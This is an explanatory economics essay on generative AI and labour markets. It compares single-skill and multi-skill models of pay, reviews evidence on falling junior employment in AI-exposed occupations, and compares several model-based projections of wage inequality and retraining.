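The expertise model uses a single skill scale. In it, a worker with more expertise can do everything a worker with less can do, and two people with the same expertise earn the same in any given occupation. If drafting is the most expert part of a lawyer's job, automating it lowers Ana's and Ben's pay alike. Autor and Thompson's data cannot test that prediction because they contain only occupation averages. Their results show that equal exposure can have different effects, but not that workers have several separate skills.

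The scale is much less convincing across occupations than within them. Dental assistants score 2.1 SD above average and computer scientists 1.3, although computer scientists earn more than twice as much. If the model were literally true, a dental assistant could do a computer scientist's job. The measure shows that few people know the words used in each job, but not that the knowledge needed for one job includes the knowledge needed for the other. This matters less when comparing an accounting clerk's tasks in 1977 and 2018, because both sets of tasks belong to the same field.

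### Who entered and who left

An occupation's average pay also depends on who enters and who leaves, as it did when Mona replaced Ana in law. *Occupation Growth, Skill Prices, and Wage Inequality* (Böhm, von Gaudecker and Schran, 2022) followed German men across 120 occupations from 1985 to 2010. Men who entered an occupation earned 21 percent less than those already in it, and men who left earned 16 percent less than those who stayed. Growing occupations therefore take in many low earners, which holds down their average pay, while shrinking ones lose low earners, which raises it.

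The number of IT experts rose by 178 percent and the number of machine operators fell by 51 percent, yet average pay rose by about 10 percent in both occupations. Böhm and colleagues estimate a model in which workers have separate skills for different occupations and can build them up. Once they account for who enters and leaves, pay for the same amount of skill rises most in the occupations that grow most. That points to changes in demand, which move pay and employment in the same direction.

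They estimate that doubling an occupation's workforce lowers its average skill by 12 percent. If the same rate applied to the American clerks, the average skill of inventory clerks would have fallen by about 17 percent and that of accounting clerks would have risen by about 7 percent. Relative to average pay in the economy, inventory clerks' pay fell by about 31 percent and accounting clerks' pay rose by about 11 percent. Changes in who did these jobs could then explain about half of the fall and more than half of the rise. This is only a rough guide, because the rate comes from German men in full-time work.

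In Autor and Thompson's account, less expert people also enter an occupation. Under the expertise model, an inventory clerk who stays loses pay because newcomers can now do her job. If only the mix of workers has changed, average pay falls but hers doesn't. Autor and Thompson tried to separate the two effects and found signs of both, but their estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

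German training records give some evidence on workers who stay in an occupation. *Expertise at Work* (2024) covers research on Germany's updates to its vocational curricula to suit new technology. In occupations exposed to that technology, workers with the new skills earned up to 5.5 percent more, while the oldest workers already in the occupation lost pay. Since some people's own pay fell, a change in the mix of workers cannot fully explain the changes in pay. An average for the occupation would combine these losses with the gains of the newly trained.

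## Employment and pay records since ChatGPT

Autor and Thompson could follow occupations over almost forty years, but the records since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 cover only about four. In the United States, these records show little sign of mass job losses but a marked fall in employment for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. AI may be displacing the least skilled workers first, or the kind of work that young people do. Something other than AI may also be responsible.

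### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. The table shows how employment changed between November 2022 and June 2026.

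| Age | Three less exposed groups | Two most exposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | +10% | −11% |
| 35–49 | Between +5% and +16% | About +10% |

Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations is at 89 percent of its 2022 level. If it had kept pace with the rest, it would be at 110 percent, so it is 19 percent lower than it would have been. In July 2025 this gap was 15 percent.

Neither youth nor exposure alone explains this. Young workers in less exposed occupations gained jobs about as fast as older ones, and older workers in the exposed occupations also gained jobs. Across all ages, employment rose by 6 percent in the whole sample and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

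Employers seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large where exposure to AI was highest as where it was lowest. Base pay hardly diverged, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs. Pay may also be slow to adjust. Averages could also hide changes within an occupation. For example, if one lawyer's pay fell and another's rose by the same amount, lawyers' average pay would not change.

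It is unclear how far the result extends beyond ADP's clients. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young workers' employment grew 2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, and the true difference could be zero. The gap in the payroll records was 13 points. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points). They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing better than others. Changes in how the survey weights its respondents explain part of the difference between the sources.

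Comparisons within firms have also become less certain. In the 2025 version of the study, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 12 log points after accounting for other changes at their firm. Using newer data and the same rules for choosing firms, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a fall of 5 log points, which could be due to chance. The estimate for the next most exposed group held up, at about 13 log points.

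### Firms that adopted AI

An exposure score measures what AI could do, not whether an employer uses it. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) therefore counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. The paper combines these advertisements with the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers. Of the 281,000 firms, 10,433 are adopters, and they employ 16 percent of the workers.

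Junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell by about 9 percent at adopters relative to other firms within six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the same firm also gives a fall of about 9 percent. The fall came mainly from adopters hiring fewer juniors, but they also promoted slightly more of their juniors to senior posts.

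The drop began in early 2023, before most adopters had placed their first such advertisement and before AI could have taken over much of anyone's job. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped recruiting for work they expected AI to do soon. IBM's chief executive, for instance, said in May 2023 that the company expected to pause hiring for roles AI could replace. If so, the early figures reflect employers' expectations more than AI's abilities, and hiring could recover where those expectations were wrong. In a second test, which counts each firm's adoption from its first advertisement, junior employment starts to fall about two quarters after adoption and is 8 percent lower after eight quarters.

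Danish records show no such fall. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links surveys about chatbot use to government data on earnings and hours, and finds no effect on either. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2 percent two years after adoption, and finds the same for early-career jobs and heavy chatbot users.

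According to the University of Chicago's summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, however, employers in Denmark added tasks such as generating content and overseeing AI, and workers who took up chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations. These moves were too few to shift average earnings. The steady average could hide gains and losses for individuals, or chatbots could have made little difference to anybody's pay.

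### Interest rates, overhiring and ordinary downturns

American interest rates began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. In the payroll records, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, and allowing for interest rates does not change that figure. The measure of this sensitivity mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss an effect on office work. Hosseini and Lichtinger add that interest rate changes between 2015 and 2021 had the same effect on junior employment at firms that later adopted AI as at other firms.

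Overhiring during the pandemic explains only part of the fall. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations changes little.

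Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point fall shrinks to 9 points. Perhaps something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Or AI may replace what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. These two explanations are hard to separate with this data because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

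Remote work is another possible explanation, because firms may be reluctant to train beginners remotely. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, find that advertisements for junior jobs in exposed occupations fell more than those for senior jobs. But the gap opened in 2021–22, showed no break when ChatGPT came out, and disappears once they adjust for each job's suitability for remote work. In the payroll records, the fall among young workers is still about 15 points after a similar adjustment. The two datasets therefore conflict, though advertisements and employment need not move together.

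Earlier downturns pose the biggest problem for the view that AI is to blame. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) ranks industries by today's exposure scores and examines the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath. It compares people aged 22 to 24 with people aged 35 to 44. The table gives changes in log employment in 21 states.

| Group | 2001 downturn | 2008–09 downturn | Since 2022 |
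|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Relative loss of the young in exposed industries | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

The last row shows the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers minus the same gap for older workers. This difference was about as large in two downturns unrelated to generative AI as it is now. A relative loss among young workers in exposed jobs is therefore not enough to identify AI as the cause.

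Older workers in exposed industries lost jobs in both earlier downturns but have not clearly lost any since 2022, and there has been no comparable recession in that time. Meng and Chen find that the figure in the last row usually lies between −0.084 and +0.083 in three-year periods without such a recession. But when they shuffle the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, 12 percent of the shuffles produce a result at least as large as the current one, so something that affected whole sectors could have produced much of the pattern.

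They also show that the split between hiring and departures depends on how one counts. A worker who starts in April and leaves in May counts as both a hire and a departure if the statistics include everyone, and as neither if they include only people employed at the end of the quarter. With the first method, departures account for most of the relative fall in employment among the young (−0.191, against −0.046 for hiring). With the second, hiring accounts for most of it (−0.148, against −0.089 for departures). The claim that firms cut hiring and kept their existing staff is therefore less certain than the fall in employment itself.

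AI has probably contributed to the fall. The gap kept widening long after the pandemic boom had unwound and interest rates had peaked, and junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI but not at others. But nobody has a reliable estimate of how much of the fall is due to AI, and in some of these data sets it might be very little.

### Two readings of the fall in junior hiring

If AI is part of the cause, there are two explanations of why it affects juniors.

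On the first view, AI displaces juniors because they are at the bottom of the skill scale. Hosseini and Lichtinger use a model like this. Suppose a firm's tasks run from 1, the simplest, to 10. Juniors do tasks 1 to 5 and seniors do the rest. AI takes over tasks 1 and 2. It also helps juniors more than seniors with the remaining tasks, as in most of the trials, so juniors can now take over task 6. That leaves them with four tasks instead of five. If the firm needs a fairly fixed mix of tasks, it also needs fewer juniors for each one, because they now work faster. A tool can therefore help juniors more than seniors at every remaining task and still reduce the number of juniors a firm wants.

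On the second reading, juniors are specialists in what economists call codified knowledge, the kind taught in universities and manuals. Experienced staff have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to write down. A new lawyer may know recent legislation better than a partner, but the partner knows which clause a particular client will refuse to sign. AI has learned from text, so it competes with the new lawyer.

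Both readings predict that junior workers lose out and senior workers don't. We can distinguish them only by looking at people whose rank predicts one outcome and whose type of work predicts the other.

| Group | If AI displaces the bottom of the scale | If AI displaces codified work |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors whose work is mostly tacit | Lose | Are largely safe |
| Experienced staff whose work is mostly codified | Are largely safe | Lose |
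| Equally paid juniors with different strengths | Fare alike | Fare differently |

The simplest form of the first reading can't apply to the whole workforce. Exposed occupations pay more on average than others and employ more graduates. If AI displaced the lowest-ranked workers, young people in low-paid jobs would have lost work first, but employment of young people in less exposed occupations grew by 10 percent. These figures so far don't show the pattern in Acemoglu and Loebbing's simulation, in which AI does most harm at the bottom of the pay scale. A single scale could still fit if AI began displacing workers somewhere in the middle, above young shop assistants and below experienced programmers.

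Employment of junior workers might also fall for a reason unrelated to skill. A firm that needs fewer people usually stops recruiting before it dismisses anyone, and recruits are mostly young. In some countries, laws protecting longer-serving staff reinforce this. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), which finds that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed ones at the same employers. According to Meng and Chen, Lodefalk and colleagues treat Sweden's protections for longer-serving staff as a possible alternative explanation. In the American payroll data, firms cut hiring of young workers in exposed occupations by more than was needed to keep numbers steady, but did not do so for other groups. That weakens the explanation for the United States but doesn't rule it out.

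### Juniors with different tasks

The best evidence that the type of work matters comes from comparing junior workers in different occupations. Anthropic publishes data on how people use its Claude models and classifies each use by whether the person hands a task to the AI or works on it with the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues relate these uses to employment.

| Age | Change in employment where handing over tasks is more common (per SD) |
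|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% |

The last two figures could be due to chance. Where people more often work together with the AI, young workers show no clear loss of employment, and employment of people in their forties is slightly higher. So the outcome for young workers has varied with what their occupation involves. Even among the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment of young workers rose in about 30 percent. But the occupations being compared also differ in pay and schooling, and a supporter of a single skill scale could say that AI has reached the level of some entry jobs and not others.

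A more direct test of the second reading uses a language model to score 7,514 job titles for how much codified and tacit knowledge the jobs require. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Only the second result holds after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation. The scores partly reflect seniority, because the prompt listed leadership, coaching and managing staff as tacit knowledge, so some of the apparent benefit of tacit knowledge may come from being a manager.

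In occupations where less than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience protects people less in such jobs. This fits the second reading if an office clerk gains less tacit knowledge in five years than a lawyer does, but it fits the first equally well if the clerk has moved up the skill scale less.

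### The same task at two levels of seniority

Hosseini and Lichtinger study changes within occupations. They used a language model to match each of 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms to tasks in O*NET, to see which tasks dropped out of the advertisements after ChatGPT's release. In junior advertisements, the most exposed tasks fell relative to the least exposed tasks by about 15 to 17 percentage points more at adopting firms than at other firms. In senior advertisements for the same occupations, exposed tasks did not become rarer.

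Rank seems to matter even for tasks with the same description, because otherwise tasks that AI can do should have disappeared from senior advertisements as well as junior ones. But the descriptions are broad. A junior who "reviews contracts" reads them for missing clauses, while a partner who does so may be deciding whether to advise a client against the deal. Employers may also keep a task in senior advertisements because the senior will now check the AI's version. The evidence is fairly weak, since the estimates for juniors are only borderline statistically significant.

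The advertisements also show no sign that juniors are taking over tasks that seniors used to do. In the ten-task example, this corresponds to juniors losing tasks 1 and 2 without gaining task 6. This is evidence against forecasts in which AI lets less skilled workers move up, at least up to early 2025, when the data end.

Differences among juniors in the same kind of firm are harder to explain with either reading. Hosseini and Lichtinger divide juniors into five groups by the prestige of their university, as rated by a language model. At adopting firms, the middle group lost most, and graduates of the most and least prestigious universities lost least. If AI simply displaced the workers at the bottom of the skill scale, graduates of the least prestigious universities should have lost most. If only exposure mattered, graduates of the most prestigious universities should have lost most, because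 they work in the most exposed jobs.

A single scale can explain that pattern if AI's knowledge is closest to that of the middle group, because in Ide and Talamàs's hierarchy autonomous AI hurts the people whose knowledge is closest to its own. The two-factor explanation is that elite graduates are exposed to AI but have other strengths that employers want, while graduates of the least prestigious universities do work that is less exposed to AI. We can't tell from university prestige which explanation is right, because it doesn't measure what each person is good at.

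AI's effect on a job also depends on how its exposure is spread across the job's tasks. Suppose AI can do 40 percent of the work in each of two jobs. In the first it can do a little of every task, and in the second it can do all the drafting and nothing else. The worker in the second job can shift her time to other tasks. Hampole and co-authors (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, studied AI that firms adopted between 2010 and 2023. As Meng and Chen report, higher average exposure reduced firms' demand for an occupation, but the loss was smaller where the exposure fell on only a few tasks. Adopting firms also became more productive and added jobs elsewhere, so their total employment changed little. The result supports models in which jobs bundle several tasks, but it doesn't show that workers' skills at those tasks differ, because workers who are equally good at every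 task could also shift their time.

None of these studies compares people who earn the same, such as Ana and Ben. The payroll data group lawyers of the same age together, and LinkedIn profiles list lawyers' job titles but don't show who drafts better.

### Highly rated freelancers

On freelance platforms, researchers can see both what services people sell and how clients rated them. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied Upwork. Compared with freelancers in other fields, those in the occupations ChatGPT affected most, such as writing and editing, got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less after its release. Freelancers with strong records were not spared these losses, and some evidence suggested that the best freelancers lost more than the rest.

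This is the opposite of the pattern expected if AI displaced the least skilled workers first. It does fit a version of the single-scale model in which AI makes a task easier. If a mediocre writer with ChatGPT produces nearly what the best writer does, clients stop paying extra for the best. The result also fits the many-skill model, because a freelancer often sells one task at a time, as Roy's hunters do. An employee has other tasks to fall back on, which may be why experience has protected employees and not freelancers.

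Teutloff and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and Losers of Generative AI*, sorted job advertisements on a freelance platform into 116 groups by the skills they asked for. Demand for skills that AI can replace, including writing and translation, fell 20 to 50 percent relative to the earlier trend, while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24 percent. Clients wanted fewer novices even for skills that AI complements. The kind of work determined which fields shrank, and experience helped people in the fields that grew. Both studies cover the first years after ChatGPT, when the tools could do much less than they can now.

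### The fields that employers name

Goldman Sachs also sees AI holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). These fields have little in common except that they involve the kind of work AI can do. Pay, for example, differs widely between customer-service agents and software developers.

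The bank counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so the count may be too high. It may also understate lost work, since the payroll and LinkedIn records suggest that employers adjust mainly by not hiring, and a count of layoffs leaves out jobs that employers never advertised.

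Goldman also estimates that data centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above its earlier trend. If skill were a single scale, a displaced graphic designer could take any of these jobs that required no more skill than her old one. But to work as an electrician, she would first have to learn the trade, even if the job paid as much as design did.

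## Projections from models estimated on workers' careers

Economists have used career records to estimate how far workers' skills are from those another job requires, how fast they could learn that job, and what it will pay once others have moved into it. They have then used these estimates to simulate the spread of AI. Of three recent projections, one describes each worker by a single skill, one by five and one by 38. The projections disagree on whether pay will become more equal and whether social skills will be worth more, but the number of skills explains only part of the disagreement.

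### Learning on the job

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, each of a worker's five skills helps with every task, and falling short of what a task requires lowers productivity. Workers in Freund and Mann's model keep the same skills for life, but here they learn by doing work that is slightly too hard for them. If a task requires $g$ more points of a skill than the worker has, on O*NET's scale from 1 to 7, a year spent on it adds

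$$g \times e^{-\lambda g}$$

points, where $\lambda$ is lower for people who learn faster. Althoff and Reichardt estimate a $\lambda$ of 3.50 for the quarter of workers with the lowest scores on a military aptitude test and 2.67 for the quarter with the highest. The table shows what those estimates imply.

| Gap between task and worker | Points learned in a year, slowest quarter | Points learned in a year, fastest quarter |
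|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.132 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

Halving a one-point gap takes the slowest learners about ten years and the fastest about five. Lise and Postel-Vinay's estimate for cognitive skill is in between, at seven and a half years. Someone who starts two points short would not close half the gap in a 40-year career. In this model, people can therefore work their way into a slightly harder job but not a much harder one.

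The model has no schools, so it leaves out training courses, the designer's most obvious route. Its workers also value a gain next year at 78 percent of the same gain today, and a gain ten years away at only 8 percent. Few of them would therefore accept low pay now to learn a better trade.

### Three channels, and what each does to pay

Althoff and Reichardt represented AI by having language models rate every O*NET task under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI cuts the time tasks take by a quarter, can do 22 percent of tasks by itself, and lowers the skill tasks require by 24 percent on average. The table shows the long-run effects. Inequality is measured by the 90–10 ratio, which is the pay of someone who earns more than 90 percent of workers divided by the pay of someone who earns more than only 10 percent of them.

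| Channel | Average pay | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | +22% | Little change |
| Automation only | +8% | Little change |
| Simplification only | −3% | Large fall |
| All three | +28% | 90–10 ratio falls by 24% |

In the model, the 90–10 ratio would fall from 2.96 before AI to about 2.25. The fall would be 13 percent with slow progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

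An example shows why simplification has this effect. Suppose a task requires a skill level of 5, and two workers have levels of 4 and 3. The gap reduces the first worker's productivity by 4 percent and the second's by 16 percent. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, the first worker becomes 4.5 percent more productive and the second 14 percent. The second worker may now also find it worthwhile to enter occupations made up of such tasks, which lowers pay in those occupations relative to others.

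The effect is large partly because workers in the model start out with very similar skills. In the estimated distribution, about two thirds of new workers are within 0.2 points of the average skill level, 3.1. The most common simplification in the moderate scenario is a full point, which is several times the usual difference between two beginners, so it removes much of what kept a beginner out of a demanding job.

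Making work easier lowers average pay by 3 percent because people learn less. A beginner at skill level 3 learns from a task that requires level 3.5, but stops learning from it if AI lowers the requirement to 2.5. AI can also turn a task that was far too hard into one she can learn from, but this happens too little to make up the difference. When all three channels operate, average verbal skill falls from 3.58 to 3.34, and the other four skills fall too. At the estimated returns to each skill, these declines lower productivity by about 7 percent.

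Althoff and Reichardt predict that the occupations people move into will often be the ones where average pay does worst. Architecture and engineering, for example, is predicted to have one of the largest increases in employment share and one of the largest falls in average pay. They also expect office work to shrink, and telemarketers to lose employment with no change in relative pay, because AI can do all 12 of their tasks and simplification hardly matters.

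The paper presents radiologists as a case in which its prediction has already held up. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. By 2024 their employment had grown by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for all workers, and their pay had grown by 30 percent, compared with 37 percent for all workers. Simplification should produce this combination of more jobs and slower pay growth. But American radiologists need about nine years of training after college, so AI can hardly have let many new people into the profession by 2024, and the slower pay growth probably has some other cause.

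The 28 percent gain assumes that using AI costs firms nothing, so Althoff and Reichardt also estimate adoption costs from surveys of who used generative AI at work in 2024. They find that adopting AI costs 28 percent of a worker's output for the slowest-learning quarter of workers and 22 percent for the fastest-learning quarter. With these costs included, average pay rises by only 0.3 percent, and the 90–10 ratio falls by 15 percent.

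The forecast for average pay therefore depends more on the assumed adoption cost than on anything about workers' skills. In the model, firms bear this cost for as long as they use AI, but most of the real costs are for training and reorganisation, which firms don't have to repeat every year. The 0.3 percent forecast is therefore more plausible for the first few years than for the long run. The fall in inequality is less sensitive to these costs, even though they are highest for the people who stand to gain most.

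### Why automation hardly changes inequality in this model

Automating drafting should separate Ana from Ben, and a model with five skills ought to be able to show it. Yet Althoff and Reichardt find that automation has little effect on relative pay. Part of the explanation is the formula. For two workers in the same occupation with skills $h$ and $h'$, it implies

$$\frac{w(h)}{w(h')} = \prod_s \left(\frac{h_s}{h'_s}\right)^{\omega_s} \times \frac{B(h)}{B(h')}$$

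where $\omega_s$ is the general return to skill $s$, and $B$ depends on how far the worker falls short of what the remaining human tasks require. Automation changes which tasks count in $B$. It has no effect on the first part, because that part is the same for every task.

Suppose Ana and Ben both have all the skills that their job requires. Neither loses anything to a skill gap, so $B$ is the same for both, before and after automation. Even if Ana is far better with words and Ben with people, automating drafting doesn't change their relative pay, because in this formula Ana's verbal skill helps her as much with clients as with drafting. For workers like these, the five skills reduce to one number, so the model behaves like one with a single skill scale.

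Gaps in workers' skills have a modest effect on how automation changes their pay. Suppose drafting and client work each take half the week. Ana is one point short of the social skill that client work requires, and Ben is one point short of the verbal skill that drafting requires. If software takes over drafting, Ben's pay rises by 4.5 percent relative to Ana's. A full point is a big gap in this model, in which most beginners differ by a few tenths.

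Althoff and Reichardt say that automation matters within an occupation only when the automated tasks have unusual skill requirements. Their data could have shown that such cases are common and important, so the small effect they find doesn't come from their assumptions alone. But the assumption that every skill helps in every task rules out the largest differences. Their robustness checks change the estimation method and the structure of demand but keep the formula with this assumption.

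Demand limits how much a productivity gain in one occupation raises its pay relative to others. When an occupation becomes more productive, it produces more, and the price of its output falls. Althoff and Reichardt set the elasticity of substitution between occupations at 1.57. At that value, if one occupation's productivity rises by 10 percent relative to others, the relative price of its output falls by about 6.4 percent, which leaves a gain of only about 3.6 percent for relative pay. Workers moving into the occupation reduce that gain further. This holds regardless of how many skills the model includes.

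The 90–10 ratio also doesn't capture some changes that matter to Ana. If she and a better-paid colleague swapped salaries, both their lives would change, but every measure of overall inequality would stay the same.

### Gains and losses inside exposed occupations

Freund and Mann assume that skill at a task helps only with that task. They estimate 38 such skills per worker and simulate automating part of each kind of task, in line with existing ratings of what language models can do. Most of the automated work is information processing. They also assume that the AI is only just productive enough to take over this work in every occupation. This limits the gain in average pay, so their averages are not comparable with the 28 percent.

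They find that moderate exposure raises workers' pay on average and high exposure lowers it. To see why, suppose a records clerk named Nora spends 60 percent of her time on records, where her log skill is 1; 20 percent on scheduling, where it is 0.4; and 20 percent on letters, where it is 0.

| What AI takes over | Share of her time | Log pay before | Log pay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
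| Letters | 20% | 0.68 | 0.85 | +0.17 |
| Records | 60% | 0.68 | 0.20 | −0.48 |

People tend to choose jobs whose main task suits them. If AI takes over a side task, they can spend more time on what they do best, but if it takes over most of the job, it has probably taken over the task that suited them. When Freund and Mann hold the mix of tasks in each job fixed, the gain at moderate exposure disappears.

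Outcomes for people in the same occupation vary widely around the average. People gain most when they stay in a highly exposed occupation and their main strength is something AI doesn't do. A typical example is a clerk who is good with customers but slow with files. People who move into exposed occupations also gain, because they no longer have to do the work that used to keep them out.

Results on who loses most have changed between versions. In 2025, Freund and Mann found that people who had specialised in the automated tasks left their occupations and took large pay cuts. Their main finding in 2026 is that people who stay in their occupations have both the biggest losses and the biggest gains, although a backup slide in the same presentation still shows the largest losses among leavers. This uncertainty makes it harder for a government to decide whom to help, because support that depends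 on losing a job would reach the leavers but miss everybody who kept an exposed job at lower pay.

Automation has a small effect across the whole pay scale in this model too. Low earners gain slightly more than high earners, because AI lowers the return to analytical skill and high earners have more of it. The two models therefore give fairly similar results for overall inequality, but they differ on how much automation separates the pay of people who used to earn the same. The formula for productivity is at least as likely to explain this difference as the number of skills, which is five in one model and 38 in the other.

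They also disagree about social skill. Freund and Mann project that its return will rise, as will the return to non-routine manual skill. Althoff and Reichardt project that all five of their skills will become less valuable, with verbal skill losing most, social skill also losing, and manual and mathematical skill holding up best. (This is a relative loss. People with high verbal skill still gain from AI in the moderate scenario, though each extra point on the seven-point scale lowers their gain by 0.8 percent.)

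Ben's prospects depend on which projection is right. In the first, AI does the drafting, so lawyers have more time for clients and his skill with them counts for more. In the second, AI also makes handling clients easier for his less tactful colleagues, so his advantage shrinks. Freund and Mann don't model this simplification of tasks. Althoff and Reichardt do, but they use language models to estimate how much AI simplifies social tasks, rather than observations of people dealing with clients.

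### One skill, with lower barriers to entry

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, show how far a model can get with one skill. Their main model uses Autor and Thompson's rule that anyone with enough expertise can do a job. AI makes workers more productive, which raises pay, and it also lowers the expertise required, which lets more people in and lowers pay. With the usual assumptions about demand,

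$$\text{change in log pay} \approx \left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right) \times \text{productivity gain} - \frac{1}{\sigma} \times \text{growth in the number of workers}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose $\sigma$ is 2 and AI makes paralegals 20 percent more productive. If lower requirements bring in 10 percent more paralegals, their pay rises by about 5 percent. If they bring in 30 percent more, it falls by about 5 percent.

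AI can lower the expertise an occupation requires by taking over its hardest tasks or by making the remaining tasks easier. Hosseini and Lichtinger had language models rate both effects for 19,265 tasks and then estimated how many more people would qualify for each occupation. That number rises with the expertise required until close to the top, where it drops sharply. Few people are just short of qualifying as surgeons, so even a large reduction in what surgery requires would let in hardly anyone. Productivity gains keep rising almost all the way up, so the top occupations get the largest gains and very little new competition.

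Pay also rises in low-wage occupations, because some of their workers leave for jobs they could not have done before. But pay rises more in high-wage occupations, so inequality between occupations increases.

Althoff and Reichardt say this simple model captures part of the effect of simplification, and in both models lower skill requirements make pay more equal. But the models give opposite results for total inequality, and the number of skills probably doesn't explain the difference. Hosseini and Lichtinger compare only average pay across occupations, so they leave out the narrowing of pay gaps between workers in the same occupation. They also find much larger productivity gains in expert occupations, and those gains affect relative pay.

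| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Althoff and Reichardt | Freund and Mann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills per worker | 1 in the main model | 5 | 38 |
| How AI changes work | Raises productivity, lowers entry requirements | Augments, automates and simplifies | Automates |
| Inequality | Rises between occupations | Falls by about a quarter | Falls slightly |
| Return to social skill | Not modelled | Falls | Rises |
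| Effect of automation on equal earners in one occupation | Not modelled | Differs a little | Differs a lot |

A forecaster who only wants to know whether pay will become more equal could use a model with one skill, and would gain more from measuring simplification, adoption costs and demand than from adding skills. Modeling more skills matters for the last two rows of the table and for forecasting what happens to people who have to change occupation.

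### Retraining upwards or sideways

The history of occupational decline is fairly reassuring. Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and compared people whose occupations declined with similar people whose occupations did not. Decline reduced average earnings over the whole period by no more than 2 to 5 percent. That loss includes the effects of lower pay, fewer years in work, and time spent unemployed or retraining, so most people evidently found other work.

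These workers probably found similar work, since people who change occupation tend to move to one with similar tasks. That helps only if the similar work still exists. For example, a bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour could earn $28 as a payroll clerk but only $20 in a warehouse.

| What AI does | Bookkeeping | Payroll | Warehouse | Best choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 | $28 | $20 | Bookkeeping | None |
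| Lowers pay in bookkeeping by 20% | $24 | $28 | $20 | Payroll | $2 |
| Lowers pay in both office jobs by 20% | $24 | $22.40 | $20 | Bookkeeping | $6 |

AI tends to affect occupations with similar skills together, because software that can process one kind of record can usually process another. If it lowers pay in both office jobs, the bookkeeper loses three times as much and stays in her job. Because she stays, more people compete for bookkeeping work, and other bookkeepers' pay falls further than if she had left. When AI also lowers pay in the occupations workers could most easily move to, a fall in demand reduces pay more and leads fewer people to change occupation.

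In the projection, the workers whom Freund and Mann call "trapped" see pay fall in the jobs they keep and in their best and second-best alternatives.

Clustering also happens on a single skill scale, for example when machines take over a block of neighbouring tasks, but the advice for workers is different. On a single scale, a worker below the automated block can retrain upwards past it, and more skill never makes anyone a worse candidate. With many skills, retraining upwards may lead from one exposed job to another. A bookkeeper who studies to become an accountant gets better at work that AI can increasingly do. Retraining sideways, say as an electrician, takes her away from that work but requires skills she has never needed.

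Hosseini and Lichtinger extend their model by replacing the single skill scale with a retraining cost for every pair of occupations. A nurse, for example, can move into medicine much more easily than into law, even if the two professions require the same amount of expertise. Hosseini and Lichtinger used language models to estimate retraining times and adjusted the other costs to match how often American workers make each kind of move. In the extended model, when AI shortens retraining, inequality between occupations falls by about 9 percent in the long run, mostly in the upper half of the pay scale. About 80 percent of this decline occurs within nine years.

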